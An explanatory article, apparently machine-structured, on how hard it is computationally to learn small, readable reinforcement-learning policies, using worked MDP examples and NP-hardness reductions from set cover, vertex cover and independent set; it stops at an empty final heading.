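# The computational cost of learning interpretable policies in reinforcement learning

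## What an interpretable policy is, and the claim that finding one is hard

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that deals with sequential choice, an agent such as a robot or a game player tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The rule it learns for choosing actions is its policy. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network whose decisions depend on thousands or millions of numerical weights that nobody can follow. Interpretable reinforcement learning looks for policies that a person can read, such as a short decision tree or a few lines of code. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) gives a common motive, which is that in fields such as driving and medicine, people need to inspect a policy before anyone deploys it. A readable policy may perform worse than a network,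 and it may also take more computing to find. The survey claims that finding a readable policy is hard in a precise mathematical sense.

### Markov decision processes and ways to write a policy

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function R. A policy π gives an action for each state. Its return is the expected total discounted reward, E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t)], where t is the time step and γ, between 0 and 1, is the factor that discounts later rewards. In reinforcement learning proper, the agent does not know T and R and has to learn from experience.

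For example, a workshop has one machine, which is model A or model B with equal probability. Its wear starts at 0. Each day the workshop either runs the machine, which raises the wear by one, up to a maximum of 3, or services it, which costs 5 and resets the wear to 0. Running model A earns 10, 6, 2 and −2 at wear levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, and running model B earns 10, 9, 8 and 7. The discount factor is 0.9. The MDP has eight states and two actions, so there are 2^8 = 256 policies that always choose the same action in the same state.

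The best of these policies services model A at wear 2 or more and never services model B. On model A, the workshop then earns 10, earns 6, pays 5 and starts again. One cycle is worth 10 + 0.9 × 6 − 0.81 × 5 = 11.35, and repeating it forever is worth 11.35 / (1 − 0.729), or about 41.9. Running model B forever earns 75.6. The policy's return is the average of the two, 58.7.

This policy can be written in many ways. A table lists an action for each of the eight states, but with twenty features of ten values each it would need 10^20 rows. A linear rule compares a weighted sum with a threshold, as in "service if wear, plus 2 for model A, is at least 4". A decision tree of depth k reaches an action after at most k yes/no questions, and two are enough for the workshop ("Is it model A?", then "Is the wear at least 2?"). A short program would read "if model A and wear ≥ 2 then service, else run",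 and programs in general can also do arithmetic or store past states. A neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units could produce the same eight decisions, but it would have 4,482 parameters, and checking one decision by hand would take 4,352 multiplications.

Suppose now that the workshop manager will accept only one question. Some of the policies still available do much better than others:

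| Policy | Return | States in which it matches the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Service if model A and wear ≥ 2 (two questions) | 58.7 | 8 of 8 |
| Service if wear ≥ 3 | 49.9 | 6 of 8 |
| Service if wear ≥ 2 | 46.9 | 6 of 8 |
| Never service (no question) | 39.0 | 6 of 8 |
| Service if model A | 12.8 | 6 of 8 |

The best one-question tree tests whether the wear is at least 3, which is not a question in the two-question tree above. Pruning the best large policy therefore won't always produce the best small one, so a tighter limit on size requires a new search.

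### Size as a stand-in for interpretability

"Interpretable" has no agreed definition, but a theorem about the computation needed to learn an interpretable policy requires one. Formal work therefore limits the policy's number of nodes or its depth, and a policy within such a limit is called small. An algorithm can count nodes, and the count doesn't depend on who reads the policy. Limiting size is also common outside reinforcement learning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a study of readable prediction models, limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can trace them.

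Size is meant to measure simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out the model's output by hand or take in the whole model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) pointed out that a model can be easy to use in the first way but hard to take in as a whole. A full tree of depth 10 contains 1,023 questions, but any single decision uses only ten of them. Someone who wants to know why the policy took a particular action can read those ten, while someone who has to approve the policy before deployment must read the entire tree. A bound on depth suits the first reader and a bound on the number of nodes suits the second, and the choice between them changes the search problem.

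Lipton also denied that any form of model is inherently interpretable. A deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Measured by number of parts, a network with two inputs, three hidden units and two outputs is far smaller than the full tree, with 17 parameters compared to 1,023 questions. He conceded that what counts as a "reasonable" amount of work is subjective, but thought the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. This helps in choosing a bound, but the range is still wide enough to include trees of both 10 and 1,000 nodes.

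A policy's size also doesn't show whether it is decomposable, a property Lipton separates from simulatability. In a decomposable model, each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. A two-question tree is not decomposable if its questions concern "feature 17", a quantity that an earlier network computed from camera images. Lipton wrote about supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict labels, and set reinforcement learning aside. Glanois and colleagues extended his notions to reinforcement learning, applying them separately to the inputs, to the model of the environment and its rewards, and to the decision-making. A bound on the policy's size covers only the decision-making. Glanois and colleagues also note that an engineer, an end-user and a legislator may find different things intelligible, which no single node count can reflect. Researchers have proposed finer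 numerical measures of interpretability, but the hardness theorems concern size and depth.

### Policies to deploy and policies that explain

A small policy can be the controller itself, or it can be a simplified description of a neural network that remains the controller. Glanois and colleagues call the first case interpretability, which is a quality of the model. They class the second as explainability, which covers methods applied from outside the model, usually after training, to clarify its decisions.

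Distillation often appears in both. It trains a simpler policy to copy the actions of a trained network, the teacher. If the copy then replaces the teacher, it should collect a high return, whereas a copy that only explains the teacher should reproduce its actions faithfully. Glanois and colleagues warn that a copy used as an explanation may be accurate only in part of the state space.

Suppose the teacher in the workshop example has learned the best policy. The four simpler policies in the table each match it in six of the eight states, so they are equally faithful copies if every state counts equally. But their returns range from 12.8 to 49.9. An algorithm that only maximises agreement with the teacher would rank them equally, even though the difference in return matters a great deal to the workshop. A claim about how much computation it takes to learn an interpretable policy therefore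 has to specify whether the algorithm should maximise agreement or return. The claim in the survey concerns policies meant for deployment.

### P, NP and NP-hardness

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the number of computing steps grows with the size of the input. A yes/no problem is in the class P if some algorithm answers every case within a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³ for an input of size n. It is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check within a polynomial number of steps. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe NP is the larger class, but nobody has proved it.

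Suppose the hosts of a wedding have three large tables and a list of pairs of guests who must not sit together. They can check a proposed seating plan against the list in minutes, so the problem is in NP. Finding a plan can be much harder. Thirty guests allow 3^30 arrangements, about 200 trillion, and each additional guest triples the number. Clever methods avoid trying them all, but no known algorithm solves every such case in polynomial time.

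Suppose a school wants to fit its exams into three time slots so that no pupil has two at once. Any wedding problem can be translated into a school problem by turning each guest into an exam and each quarrelling pair into a pupil who sits both exams. A valid timetable exists exactly when a valid seating plan does. Such a translation is called a reduction if it takes only polynomial time. A fast method for timetables would therefore give a fast method for weddings, so timetabling is at least as hard as seating. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and both of these problems are NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves all cases of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

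To prove a new problem hard, one translates a known hard problem into it. Translating the new problem into the old one proves only that the new problem is no harder than the old. A small change to a problem can change its difficulty. The wedding problem is in P with two tables instead of three, because the hosts can seat one guest, put everyone who quarrels with that guest at the other table, and continue in the same way until everyone is seated or two guests who quarrel must share a table.

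### The claim and its three steps

Near the end of the survey, under the heading "Interpretability vs Scalability", Glanois and colleagues say they expect a fully interpretable method to require a lot of computation. Their reason is that learning an interpretable policy is similar to program synthesis, "which is known to be an NP-hard problem". They infer that more interpretable algorithms may scale less well. They offer no proof, and they cite another survey for program synthesis.

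In the 2021 preprint of their survey, Glanois, Weng and colleagues called program synthesis NP-hard. In the same passage of the version published in *Machine Learning* (2024), they instead write that it requires searching a discrete space that grows exponentially with the size of the solution. They still mention the possible trade-off.

The argument has three steps: a resemblance, a hardness result and a trade-off.

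Finding a small policy can be treated as program synthesis, but this doesn't prove that it is hard. *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017), the survey that Glanois and colleagues cite, defines synthesis as the automatic search for a program, in a given language, that does what the user wants. A small policy is such a program, and the user's requirement can be "collect a return of at least v". This shows that a general synthesiser could find policies, but policy search might still be an easy special case of synthesis, as seating at two tables is of seating at any number of tables. A hardness proof has to go in the other direction, starting from a problem known to be NP-hard and encoding it as an MDP with a bound on the size of the policy.

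Program synthesis is a family of problems that vary in difficulty. Gulwani and colleagues state that synthesis is undecidable when the language can express any computation and the constraints are arbitrary, meaning that no algorithm solves it, however long it runs. Synthesis is trivial for a language with only ten programs. It can be NP-hard somewhere between these extremes, but a claim of NP-hardness has to state the language, the bound and the kind of specification, and the preprint states none of them.

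The search space does grow exponentially, as the journal version says. Gulwani and colleagues illustrate this with a technique, state of the art in 2017, that could explore a space of 10^79 programs, whereas finding an expert's implementation of MD5, a standard function for computing checksums, would mean exploring 10^5943. But a large space does not by itself make a problem hard. The number of routes across a city also grows very quickly with the number of junctions, yet a navigation device finds the shortest one almost at once, because the problem's structure lets the algorithm discard most routes without examining them. A problem is hard only if no such shortcut works in every case, and counting candidates cannot establish that.

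The trade-off is the step that matters most to someone with a computing budget, and it does not follow from the other two. If making policies more interpretable means bounding their size more tightly, there are fewer candidates to search. The workshop has 256 policies, but only ten fit in a tree with at most one question, and a person could try all ten in an afternoon. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) also found that restricting the candidates let the search succeed with less computation, in their case when synthesising programs for a racing task. Given a sketch, which is a program with holes for the search to fill, their method found programs that could finish the race. Without one, the policy language allowed so many programs that the search could not reliably find one that completed a lap.

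However, in their review of methods that search directly among readable policies, Glanois and colleagues report that most work with fully interpretable policies deals with small toy problems. They attribute this to the need to solve the task and keep the policy readable at the same time, two aims that conflict more as problems grow. Their observation describes the algorithms of the time and doesn't show whether the obstacle is a mathematical limit or a lack of good methods. Some of the difficulty may also be that a large task has no small policy with a good return, whatever the algorithm. In the workshop, a manager who insists on one question loses the 8.8 units of return that a second would add, and no amount of computing can recover them.

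## Stating the search for an interpretable policy as program synthesis

The workshop manager who allows only one question has posed an instance of a general problem. Its input is an MDP M, a grammar G and a size bound k. A grammar is a set of rules that generates all the programs of a language. For decision trees one rule is enough: a policy is either an action, or a yes/no question followed by two policies, one for each answer. If G_k stands for the programs that G generates within the bound, and R(e) for the return of program e in M, the problem is to find

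e* = arg max R(e), over all e in G_k.

Complexity theorists work with a yes/no version, in which the input also includes a target v and the task is to decide whether G_k contains a program with a return of at least v. In the workshop, with v = 50, the answer is no for one question and yes for two.

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* addresses a closely related problem in which the agent sees only part of the state, such as a car's sensor readings, so a program takes the history of observations and actions as its input. A restricted grammar, called a sketch, replaces both G and k, and the sketch for the racing task doesn't limit program length. In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, the programs are decision trees of depth at most k, and each test compares one state variable with a constant,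 such as "x ≤ 3".

The formal problem takes k as given, and in practice researchers choose it by judgement. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which presents a method for learning readable scheduling programs, follows an earlier method in using a maximum depth of 4 and recommends choosing the depth to suit the task's complexity.

### The slippery maze

Andriushchenko and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot in a small maze. The robot starts in the bottom left cell and has to reach the exit in as few steps as possible. It can move up, down, left or right, but with 10% probability it slips into a neighbouring cell it did not aim for. If it moves against a wall, it stays where it is. Minimising the expected number of steps is the same as maximising the return with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting.

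Exactly one policy is optimal, and it takes 12.8 steps on average. The smallest tree that expresses it has depth 4, which allows up to 15 questions. The best tree of depth 2, with at most three questions, takes 13.3 steps. Halving the depth adds half a step, or about 4%.

The optimal policy needs a deep tree partly because slips can carry the robot into any cell under any policy, so the tree has to give the right action even in cells the robot rarely enters. The shallow tree steers the robot away from a staircase-shaped area in the upper left corner and gives poor actions inside it. In one cell, its action is to move right, into a wall, and the robot stays there until it slips into the cell above. A slip happens at most one time in ten, so getting out takes at least ten steps on average. Since an average run is only half a step longer than the optimum, the robot must rarely end up in that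 cell.

A method that first computes the optimal policy and then tries to write it as a tree of depth 2 would fail here, because no tree of that depth represents it. Andriushchenko and colleagues call the task of fitting a given policy into a tree the mapping problem. They distinguish it from the synthesis problem, which is to find the best policy among those that fit. The distinction matters even when the policy must be optimal, because an MDP can have many optimal policies. In their experiments, they found optimal policies that fit into a tree of depth 2, although the optimal policy computed by Storm, a standard tool for analysing MDPs, did not fit into one of depth 5.

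### Grammar, holes, specification and checker

The search for an interpretable policy has similar parts to a standard form of program synthesis. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik and colleagues, extends the classical task of finding a program that meets a logical formula by also restricting the program's form. The user supplies a grammar and a formula that contains an unknown function f. The synthesiser looks for an expression from the grammar that makes the formula true for all inputs when substituted for f. For example, the formula might require that f(x, y) be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of the two. If the grammar allows comparisons and conditionals, "if x ≥ y then x else y" is a solution.

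| Part | Program synthesis | Search for a small policy |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Programs that the user allows | Trees or programs that the reader can follow |
| Hole | A missing constant or expression in a partial program | The variable, threshold or action at a node of the tree |
| Specification | A formula that must hold for every input | A return that is as high as possible, or at least v |
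| Checker | A verifier that accepts the program or gives a counterexample | A calculation of the return, or an average over trial runs |
| Size | Often a preference among correct programs | A fixed limit |

In one example from Gulwani and colleagues, a partial program has a hole for an integer h that must satisfy h · x = x + x + x for every x, and the synthesiser fills in 3. A decision tree of fixed shape can also be treated as a partial program with holes. At depth 2, each of the three questions has one hole for the variable and one for the threshold, and each of the four leaves has one for the action. Filling these ten holes determines the policy.

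Gulwani and colleagues use size mainly to rank programs that already meet the specification. A smaller program is often more readable, faster and more general, but they point out that a program that always gives the same output is the smallest of all and rarely useful. The policy problem avoids this by maximising the return within the size limit. In the workshop, the smallest policy is "never service", and a tree with one question earns a higher return.

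### Counting the candidates

Suppose there are p possible questions and a possible actions. A full tree of depth k has 2^k − 1 questions and 2^k leaves, so there are at most p^(2^k − 1) · a^(2^k) such trees. An MDP with four state variables and ten thresholds for each has p = 40. With four actions, the upper bounds are as follows.

| Depth | Questions in the tree | Number of trees | Time at a million trees per second |
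|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 640 | less than a millisecond |
| 2 | 3 | 1.6 × 10^7 | 16 seconds |
| 3 | 7 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 340 years |
| 4 | 15 | 4.6 × 10^33 | 1.5 × 10^20 years |

A tree of depth k + 1 consists of a question and two trees of depth k. Each extra level therefore squares the number of trees and multiplies the result by p. The count is exponential in the number of nodes and doubly exponential in the depth, so raising the depth limit by one increases it much more than allowing one more question does.

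There are fewer policies than trees, because different trees can make the same decisions. The workshop has four possible questions (whether the machine is model A, and whether the wear is at least 1, 2 or 3) and two actions, which gives 1,024 full trees of depth 2. These trees express only 96 different policies. A search that recognised duplicates before checking them would save about nine tenths of the work in this case.

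Richer languages have more candidates at the same depth. The racing sketch in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* lets a condition join simpler ones with "and" or "or". If every question in a tree could join two of the 40 basic questions this way, there would be 1,600 possible questions, and the number of trees of depth 2 would rise from 16 million to about 10^12. The sketch also allows unlimited nesting of conditionals, and its constants are real numbers, so the set of programs is infinite.

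Loops enlarge the space in another way. The same paper's policy language has a loop construct, fold, that runs an operation such as addition over past observations. A fold is short to write, but it lets the policy use a sequence of observations. If a sensor has ten possible readings, a policy that uses only the latest one has ten cases to handle, while one that uses the last five has up to 100,000. The racing experiments limited fold to the last five observations.

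### Checking a policy by its return

Synthesis tools don't have to try every candidate, because a failed candidate can rule out many others. In counterexample-guided synthesis, a search component proposes a program that fits a short list of examples. A verifier then looks for an input on which the program violates the specification and adds it to the list, which excludes every program that gives the wrong output for that input from the rest of the search. Gulwani and colleagues trace the method on the maximum of two numbers. The first example is that (0, 1) must give 1, and the search proposes "y". The verifier finds that this fails on (1, 0), which must also give 1, so the search proposes the constant 1. That fails on (0, 0), so the search proposes "x + y", which fails on (1, 1). The search eventually reaches "if x ≥ y then x else y".

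A low return doesn't identify a faulty decision in this way. The best one-question tree in the workshop services the machine if the wear is at least 3, so it runs model A at wear 2, where the best policy overall would service it. If a checker reported that state as a counterexample, moving the threshold to 2 would correct the action there but lower the return from 49.9 to 46.9, because the tree would then also service model B at wear 2. Whether an action is a mistake depends on the rest of the policy and on how large the policy may be.

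In *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Chaudhuri makes the same distinction between classical synthesis, which looks for a program that satisfies a logical specification, and newer methods that minimise an objective function. Logical reasoning can rule out programs that cannot work, but in Chaudhuri's view it helps little when a problem has few strict logical requirements, and it offers no way to find the best program. Finding a small policy with a high return is a problem of this kind.

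In reinforcement learning proper, the checker's number is also noisy, because an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can only average the rewards from trial runs. In the workshop, a run with the threshold at 3 yields 38.9 if the machine is model A and 60.9 if it is model B. A run with the threshold at 2 yields 41.9 or 51.8. The true averages differ by 3.0, and 64 runs of each policy are barely enough to tell which is better, since the standard error on the difference is still about 1.5. If the difference were half as large, it would take four times as many runs to detect. At 64 runs per candidate, checking all 16 million trees of depth 2 in the earlier count would take about a billion runs.

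Changing a policy also changes the states in which the checker tests it, whereas a program that computes a maximum must handle the same inputs however it is written. If the workshop services every machine at wear 2, no machine reaches wear 3, so the action at wear 3 has no effect on the return. That action starts to matter if the action at wear 2 changes to "run". *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a steering program that drives the car into a wall, a situation missing from the trained network's recorded runs because it never arises under that network. The return can also vary irregularly between similar programs, which is one reason the paper's search imitates a network instead of optimizing the return directly.

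These differences shrink when the environment is known or the requirement is logical. In the maze, a computer can calculate the expected number of steps exactly, so there is no noise. With a safety requirement, a starting state from which the program reaches danger is a counterexample in the usual sense. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2019 method that uses counterexample-guided synthesis to find a program that stays close to a trained network's policy and avoids unsafe states. Andriushchenko and colleagues list the use of counterexamples for small trees that maximise a return as future work.

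### How hard program synthesis is

The 2021 preprint of the survey by Glanois and colleagues states that program synthesis is NP-hard. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) repeats this when it asks whether interpretable policies can be computed for environments with many dimensions. It cites the 2024 version of the survey for the claim, although Glanois and colleagues had reworded the passage by then. Both works cite Gulwani and colleagues, who call the search through a space of programs "a hard combinatorial problem". Gulwani and colleagues also report that unrestricted synthesis is undecidable, which is a much stronger obstacle than NP-hardness but applies to a much more general problem than finding a small policy.

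Program synthesis can be undecidable even when the programs have no loops. *What's Decidable about Syntax-Guided Synthesis?* (Caulfield, Rabe and colleagues, 2015) proves this for formulas with uninterpreted functions, which are functions assumed only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. The grammar in the proof generates a chain of if-then-else tests that resembles a readable list of rules, except that the expressions at the ends of the branches can be arbitrarily long. For a restricted form of the same logic, the problem is decidable but EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm for it needs more than polynomial time on some inputs, whether or not P equals NP.

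A size bound removes this source of undecidability. If the language has finitely many symbols, only finitely many programs fit within the bound, and a computer can try them all as long as it can check each one. Some problems are decidable without a bound. Caulfield and colleagues gave an algorithm for grammars that generate expression trees when variables take finitely many values. In *Decidable Synthesis of Programs with Uninterpreted Functions* (2019), Krogmeier, Mathur and colleagues showed that a synthesis problem is decidable even for programs with loops and unlimited size, provided that the programs obey a restriction called coherence.

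When a program has finitely many holes, and the holes and inputs have finitely many values, it is decidable whether there exists a filling that meets the specification for all inputs. *Decidable Fragment of Second Order Logic With Applications to Program Synthesis* (Madhusudan, Mathur and colleagues, 2018) models synthesis with formulas of this "exists, for all" form. The problem is probably harder than any problem in NP. A proposed filling is not a proof that can be checked quickly, because a program with n input bits has 2^n possible inputs.

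Synthesis can be compared with NP through a problem about formulas with true/false variables. The variables are divided into two groups, and the problem is to decide whether some setting of the first group makes the formula true for every setting of the second. This problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and equals it only if every "no" answer to an NP problem also has a short proof, which most researchers think is false. The formula problem becomes a synthesis problem when the first group serves as the holes and the second as the inputs, so synthesis is at least as hard.

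Program synthesis is easier when the specification is a fixed list of examples. Alur, Singh and colleagues describe this version in *Search-based Program Synthesis* using FlashFill, a Microsoft Excel feature that completes a column after the user types a few entries. The synthesiser must find a program in FlashFill's language that agrees with all the examples. If the program must also be short and run quickly, a proposed solution can be checked by running it on each example, so the problem is in NP. Whether it is also NP-hard depends on the language, and Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is for general programs. If the bound on program size is constant, the problem is in P. For example, with p possible questions and a possible actions, there are at most p³ · a⁴ trees of depth 2, which is polynomial in p and a.

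The search for a small policy in a fully listed MDP most resembles this last version. A computer can find the return of a proposed tree in polynomial time by solving a linear system with one equation per state. The yes/no version of the policy problem is therefore in NP.

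## How hard the problem is when the environment is fully known

When the input lists every state of an MDP with its transition probabilities and rewards, the search for a good small tree is in NP, but membership in NP does not determine whether it is hard. The search is easy if the policy can be any size.

### The best policy of any size

Linear programming finds an optimal policy in polynomial time. It maximises a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to equations and inequalities in which the unknowns are never multiplied together. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, give the program in terms of costs, and it works in the same way with rewards. Each pair of a state s and an action a has an unknown x(s, a), the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. The program maximises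 Σ x(s, a) R(s, a), where no x may be negative and every state s′ must satisfy

Σ_a x(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} T(s′ | s, a) x(s, a).

Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. Under this equation, the time spent in a state equals the time that flows into it, from the start or from other states. The workshop problem has 16 unknowns and 8 equations, and solving them gives the policy with a return of 58.7 without searching through all 256 policies.

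Linear programming no longer applies when the policy's size is limited. Suppose the manager allows no questions, but the workshop may service the machine at random with some fixed probability. Then x(s, a) must equal x(s) · π(a), where x(s) is the time spent in state s and π(a) is the probability of action a, the same in every state. Both factors are unknown, so the program is no longer linear. Programs with such products are NP-hard in general, but those that come from MDPs might have a structure that makes them easy, so proving that a size limit makes the problem hard requires a reduction from a problem known to be hard.

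### A reduction from set cover

A city can afford k fire stations and wants every district to be within reach of one. Each possible site serves a certain set of districts. Deciding whether some k sites together serve every district is called set cover, a classic NP-hard problem.

*Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) describes a construction, variously attributed to Levin, Angluin and Haussler, that turns set cover into a learning problem. The construction also works for an MDP with a single decision. Each element becomes a state with one binary variable per set, which is 1 if the element belongs to that set. In one additional state, every variable is 0. The agent starts in one of these states at random and either accepts or rejects, which ends the episode. It earns 1 for accepting an element or rejecting the all-zero state, and 0 otherwise.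 Each question in the policy's decision tree asks whether one variable is 1.

A tree with at most k questions can earn the full return of 1 exactly when some k of the sets cover every element. If they do, the tree tests them one after another, accepts at the first "yes" and rejects if every answer is "no". This earns the full return because every element gets at least one "yes" and the all-zero state gets none.

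Conversely, suppose a tree with at most k questions earns the full return. For the all-zero state, the answer to every question on its path is "no", and the path ends at a leaf that rejects. An element that belonged to none of the sets on that path would reach the same leaf and be wrongly rejected. So those sets, of which there are at most k, cover every element. Since this argument uses only one path, it also holds for a limit on depth. The policy problem is therefore NP-complete whether the limit is on the number of questions or on the depth.

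With the sets A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {4, 5, 6} and C = {2, 3, 4, 5}, elements 2 and 3 have the same variable values, so they form a single state with twice the starting probability. Elements 4 and 5 form another such state for the same reason.

| State | In A? | In B? | In C? | Starting probability | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/7 | accept |
| Elements 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/7 | accept |
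| Elements 4 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/7 | accept |
| Element 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/7 | accept |
| All-zero state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/7 | reject |

Common methods for building trees choose one question at a time, taking the one with the highest information gain. This measures, in bits, how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the right action. The gain is 0.20 for C and 0.13 for A or B, so these methods ask about C first. That question does not distinguish elements 1 and 6 from the all-zero state, so the tree must also ask about A and B, for a total of three questions. A tree that skips C needs only two, because A and B together cover every element.

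The return does little to guide a search here. After querying C and A, the tree can't distinguish element 6 from the all-zero state, and it has a return of 6/7, the same as a policy that accepts everything without any queries.

The reduction needs k to be part of the input, since the problem is in P for any fixed k. It also rules out only exact methods. It doesn't show that a return slightly below the best is hard to reach, because with m elements, accepting everything already earns m/(m + 1). Koch and colleagues point out the same weakness in the learning version and use a different construction to prove hardness when the tree may be wrong on a small constant share of cases.

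### One decision or several

The set cover MDP ends after one action, so it involves no planning. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion from the practical problem of finding readable rules for deciding which COVID-19 patients should get a ventilator during a shortage. Their policies use a separate tree at each decision time. New York State's official guidelines have three such times: when a patient first needs a ventilator, and after 48 and 120 hours on it.

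They proved that with one decision time, finding the best tree policy is equivalent to finding the classification tree that labels data points with the smallest weighted error. States correspond to data points, actions to labels and costs to weights. They inferred that the policy problem is NP-hard from a 1976 theorem by Hyafil and Rivest. According to Koch and colleagues, that theorem concerns trees whose tests can be more complex than checking the value of a single variable. The triage trees test one variable at a time, and the set cover reduction directly proves NP-hardness for such trees.

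With one decision time, the only hard part is choosing the questions. Once they are fixed, the best action at each leaf is the one with the lowest total cost over the states that reach it, much like a majority vote.

When the agent makes several decisions, even choosing the action at each leaf becomes hard. In *Interpretable Optimal Stopping*, Ciocan and Mišić (2018) studied problems in which an agent watches a process and decides at each moment whether to stop it and collect a reward or let it continue. Examples include deciding when to exercise a financial option and whether to accept an organ offered for transplant. Each leaf of their trees is labeled "stop" or "go", and they look for the tree with the highest average reward over a set of recorded runs. They proved that three simplified versions of this problem are NP-hard, including one in which the tree's questions are fixed and only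 the leaf actions must be chosen.

A reduction from another classic NP-hard problem, vertex cover, shows how this can happen. A town wants to post wardens at as few junctions as possible, so that every street has a warden at one end or the other. To turn this into a stopping problem, give the tree one leaf for each junction and one final leaf, and create two kinds of run:

- For each street, a run visits the leaves of its two junctions in turn. Stopping at either pays 1.
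- For each junction, a run visits that junction's leaf, where stopping pays nothing, and then the final leaf, where stopping pays 1.

The tree does not test whether a run belongs to a street or a junction, so each junction's leaf applies to both kinds. If the leaf says "stop", which corresponds to placing a warden there, the policy collects 1 from every street that ends at the junction but loses the 1 from the junction's own run. If w such leaves together cover every street, the total reward is the number of streets plus the number of junctions minus w. Adding a warden to a street that has none gains at least 1 and loses at most 1, so some best policy covers every street. Subtracting that policy's total reward from the number of streets plus the number of junctions gives the smallest possible number of wardens. For example, with three junctions in a row joined by two streets, stopping only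 at the middle junction earns 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, while stopping at the two outer ones earns 2 + 3 − 2 = 3.

A majority vote at each leaf fails here because a run passes through several leaves, so whether "stop" is the right action at the first leaf depends on what the policy does at the next.

### States that share a leaf

In an MDP with no limit on the policy's size, the action chosen in one state never restricts the action in another. Grand-Clément and colleagues call this property rectangularity. It lets an algorithm work backwards from the last decision and choose the best action for each state separately. A tree policy lacks this property because it must assign the same action to every state in a leaf. The best action for a leaf then depends on how often each of its states occurs, which depends on the starting probabilities and the policy's other actions.

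In the workshop example, the best policy with no size limit is the same whatever the starting probability of each model, but the best tree with one question depends on those probabilities. That tree services the machine at wear 3 if the probability of model A is between about 29% and 75%, at wear 2 if it is higher, and never if it is lower.

Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that the best tree policy may depend on the starting probabilities and on the history of past states and actions. If the workshop remembered which model it had on the first day, it could act on that knowledge even though its tree uses only wear. A reader would then have to follow the history as well as the tree. They therefore consider only policies without memory, and compute them with a heuristic that works backwards through the decision times. At each time, the probability of each state is unknown because the earlier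 actions have not yet been chosen, so the heuristic treats all states as equally likely. They consider it hard to prove any guarantee for the resulting policy.

The same difficulty arises in a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state. A memoryless policy chooses its action using only the latest observation. Once a tree's questions are fixed, the leaf that a state reaches serves as its observation, and choosing the leaf actions means finding the best memoryless policy. Conversely, if each state of a POMDP produces one observation, that observation can be a variable of the state, and a fixed tree can have one leaf for each of its values. Hardness results for memoryless policies in such POMDPs therefore also apply to choosing leaf actions. Vlassis and colleagues report that the yes/no version of the memoryless problem is NP-complete when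 the policy must assign a single action to each observation, and credit Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) and Littman (1994).

Giving up memory makes the computation easier for an agent that cannot see the state. *My Brain is Full* (2013), which studies controllers with limited memory, reports that finding an optimal policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-hard over a limited number of steps and uncomputable over an unlimited one. PSPACE, which contains NP, is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Finding the best memoryless policy is only NP-hard. The same restriction makes the problem harder in an MDP whose states are visible.

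Vlassis and colleagues also studied the extreme case of a "blind" policy, which observes nothing and corresponds to a tree with no questions. Finding the best blind policy is easy if it must always take the same action, because a computer can evaluate each action in turn. If the policy may choose at random, with the same probabilities at every step, finding the best probabilities is NP-hard.

The proof starts from the independent set problem, which is NP-hard: given a network of points, each linked to three others, decide whether some j of the points have no links among them. In the corresponding MDP, every point is both a state and an action, and taking an action moves the agent to the state of the same name. The current state is therefore the previous action, and the agent incurs a penalty whenever two successive random choices are equal or linked. Spreading the probability evenly over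 j unlinked points makes this happen one time in j, while spreading it over three points that are all linked to each other makes it happen every time. A theorem by Motzkin and Straus says that no choice of probabilities does better than an even spread over the largest unlinked group, so the lowest possible penalty determines the size of that group.

A policy can also be too small even when it can distinguish between any states. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998) limited only the number of steps in a plan. Each step has one action, and the choice of next step can depend on the state in any way. Their proof uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of true/false variables meets every condition (clause) in a list. The environment picks one clause at random, and the plan then gives each variable a value.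 The plan reaches the goal if those values satisfy the clause.

If the two clauses are "x is true" and "x is false", an unrestricted policy can set x according to which clause came up, so it always reaches the goal. A plan of three steps, "start", "set x" and "end", can set x to only one value, so it succeeds half the time. With many variables and clauses, a short plan that always succeeds exists only if one setting of the variables satisfies all the clauses, so finding such a plan is NP-hard. Littman and colleagues also found that if a plan with loops is allowed at least as many steps as the environment has states, or at least as many as it has actions, it can express an optimal policy and the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

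### Environments described by variables

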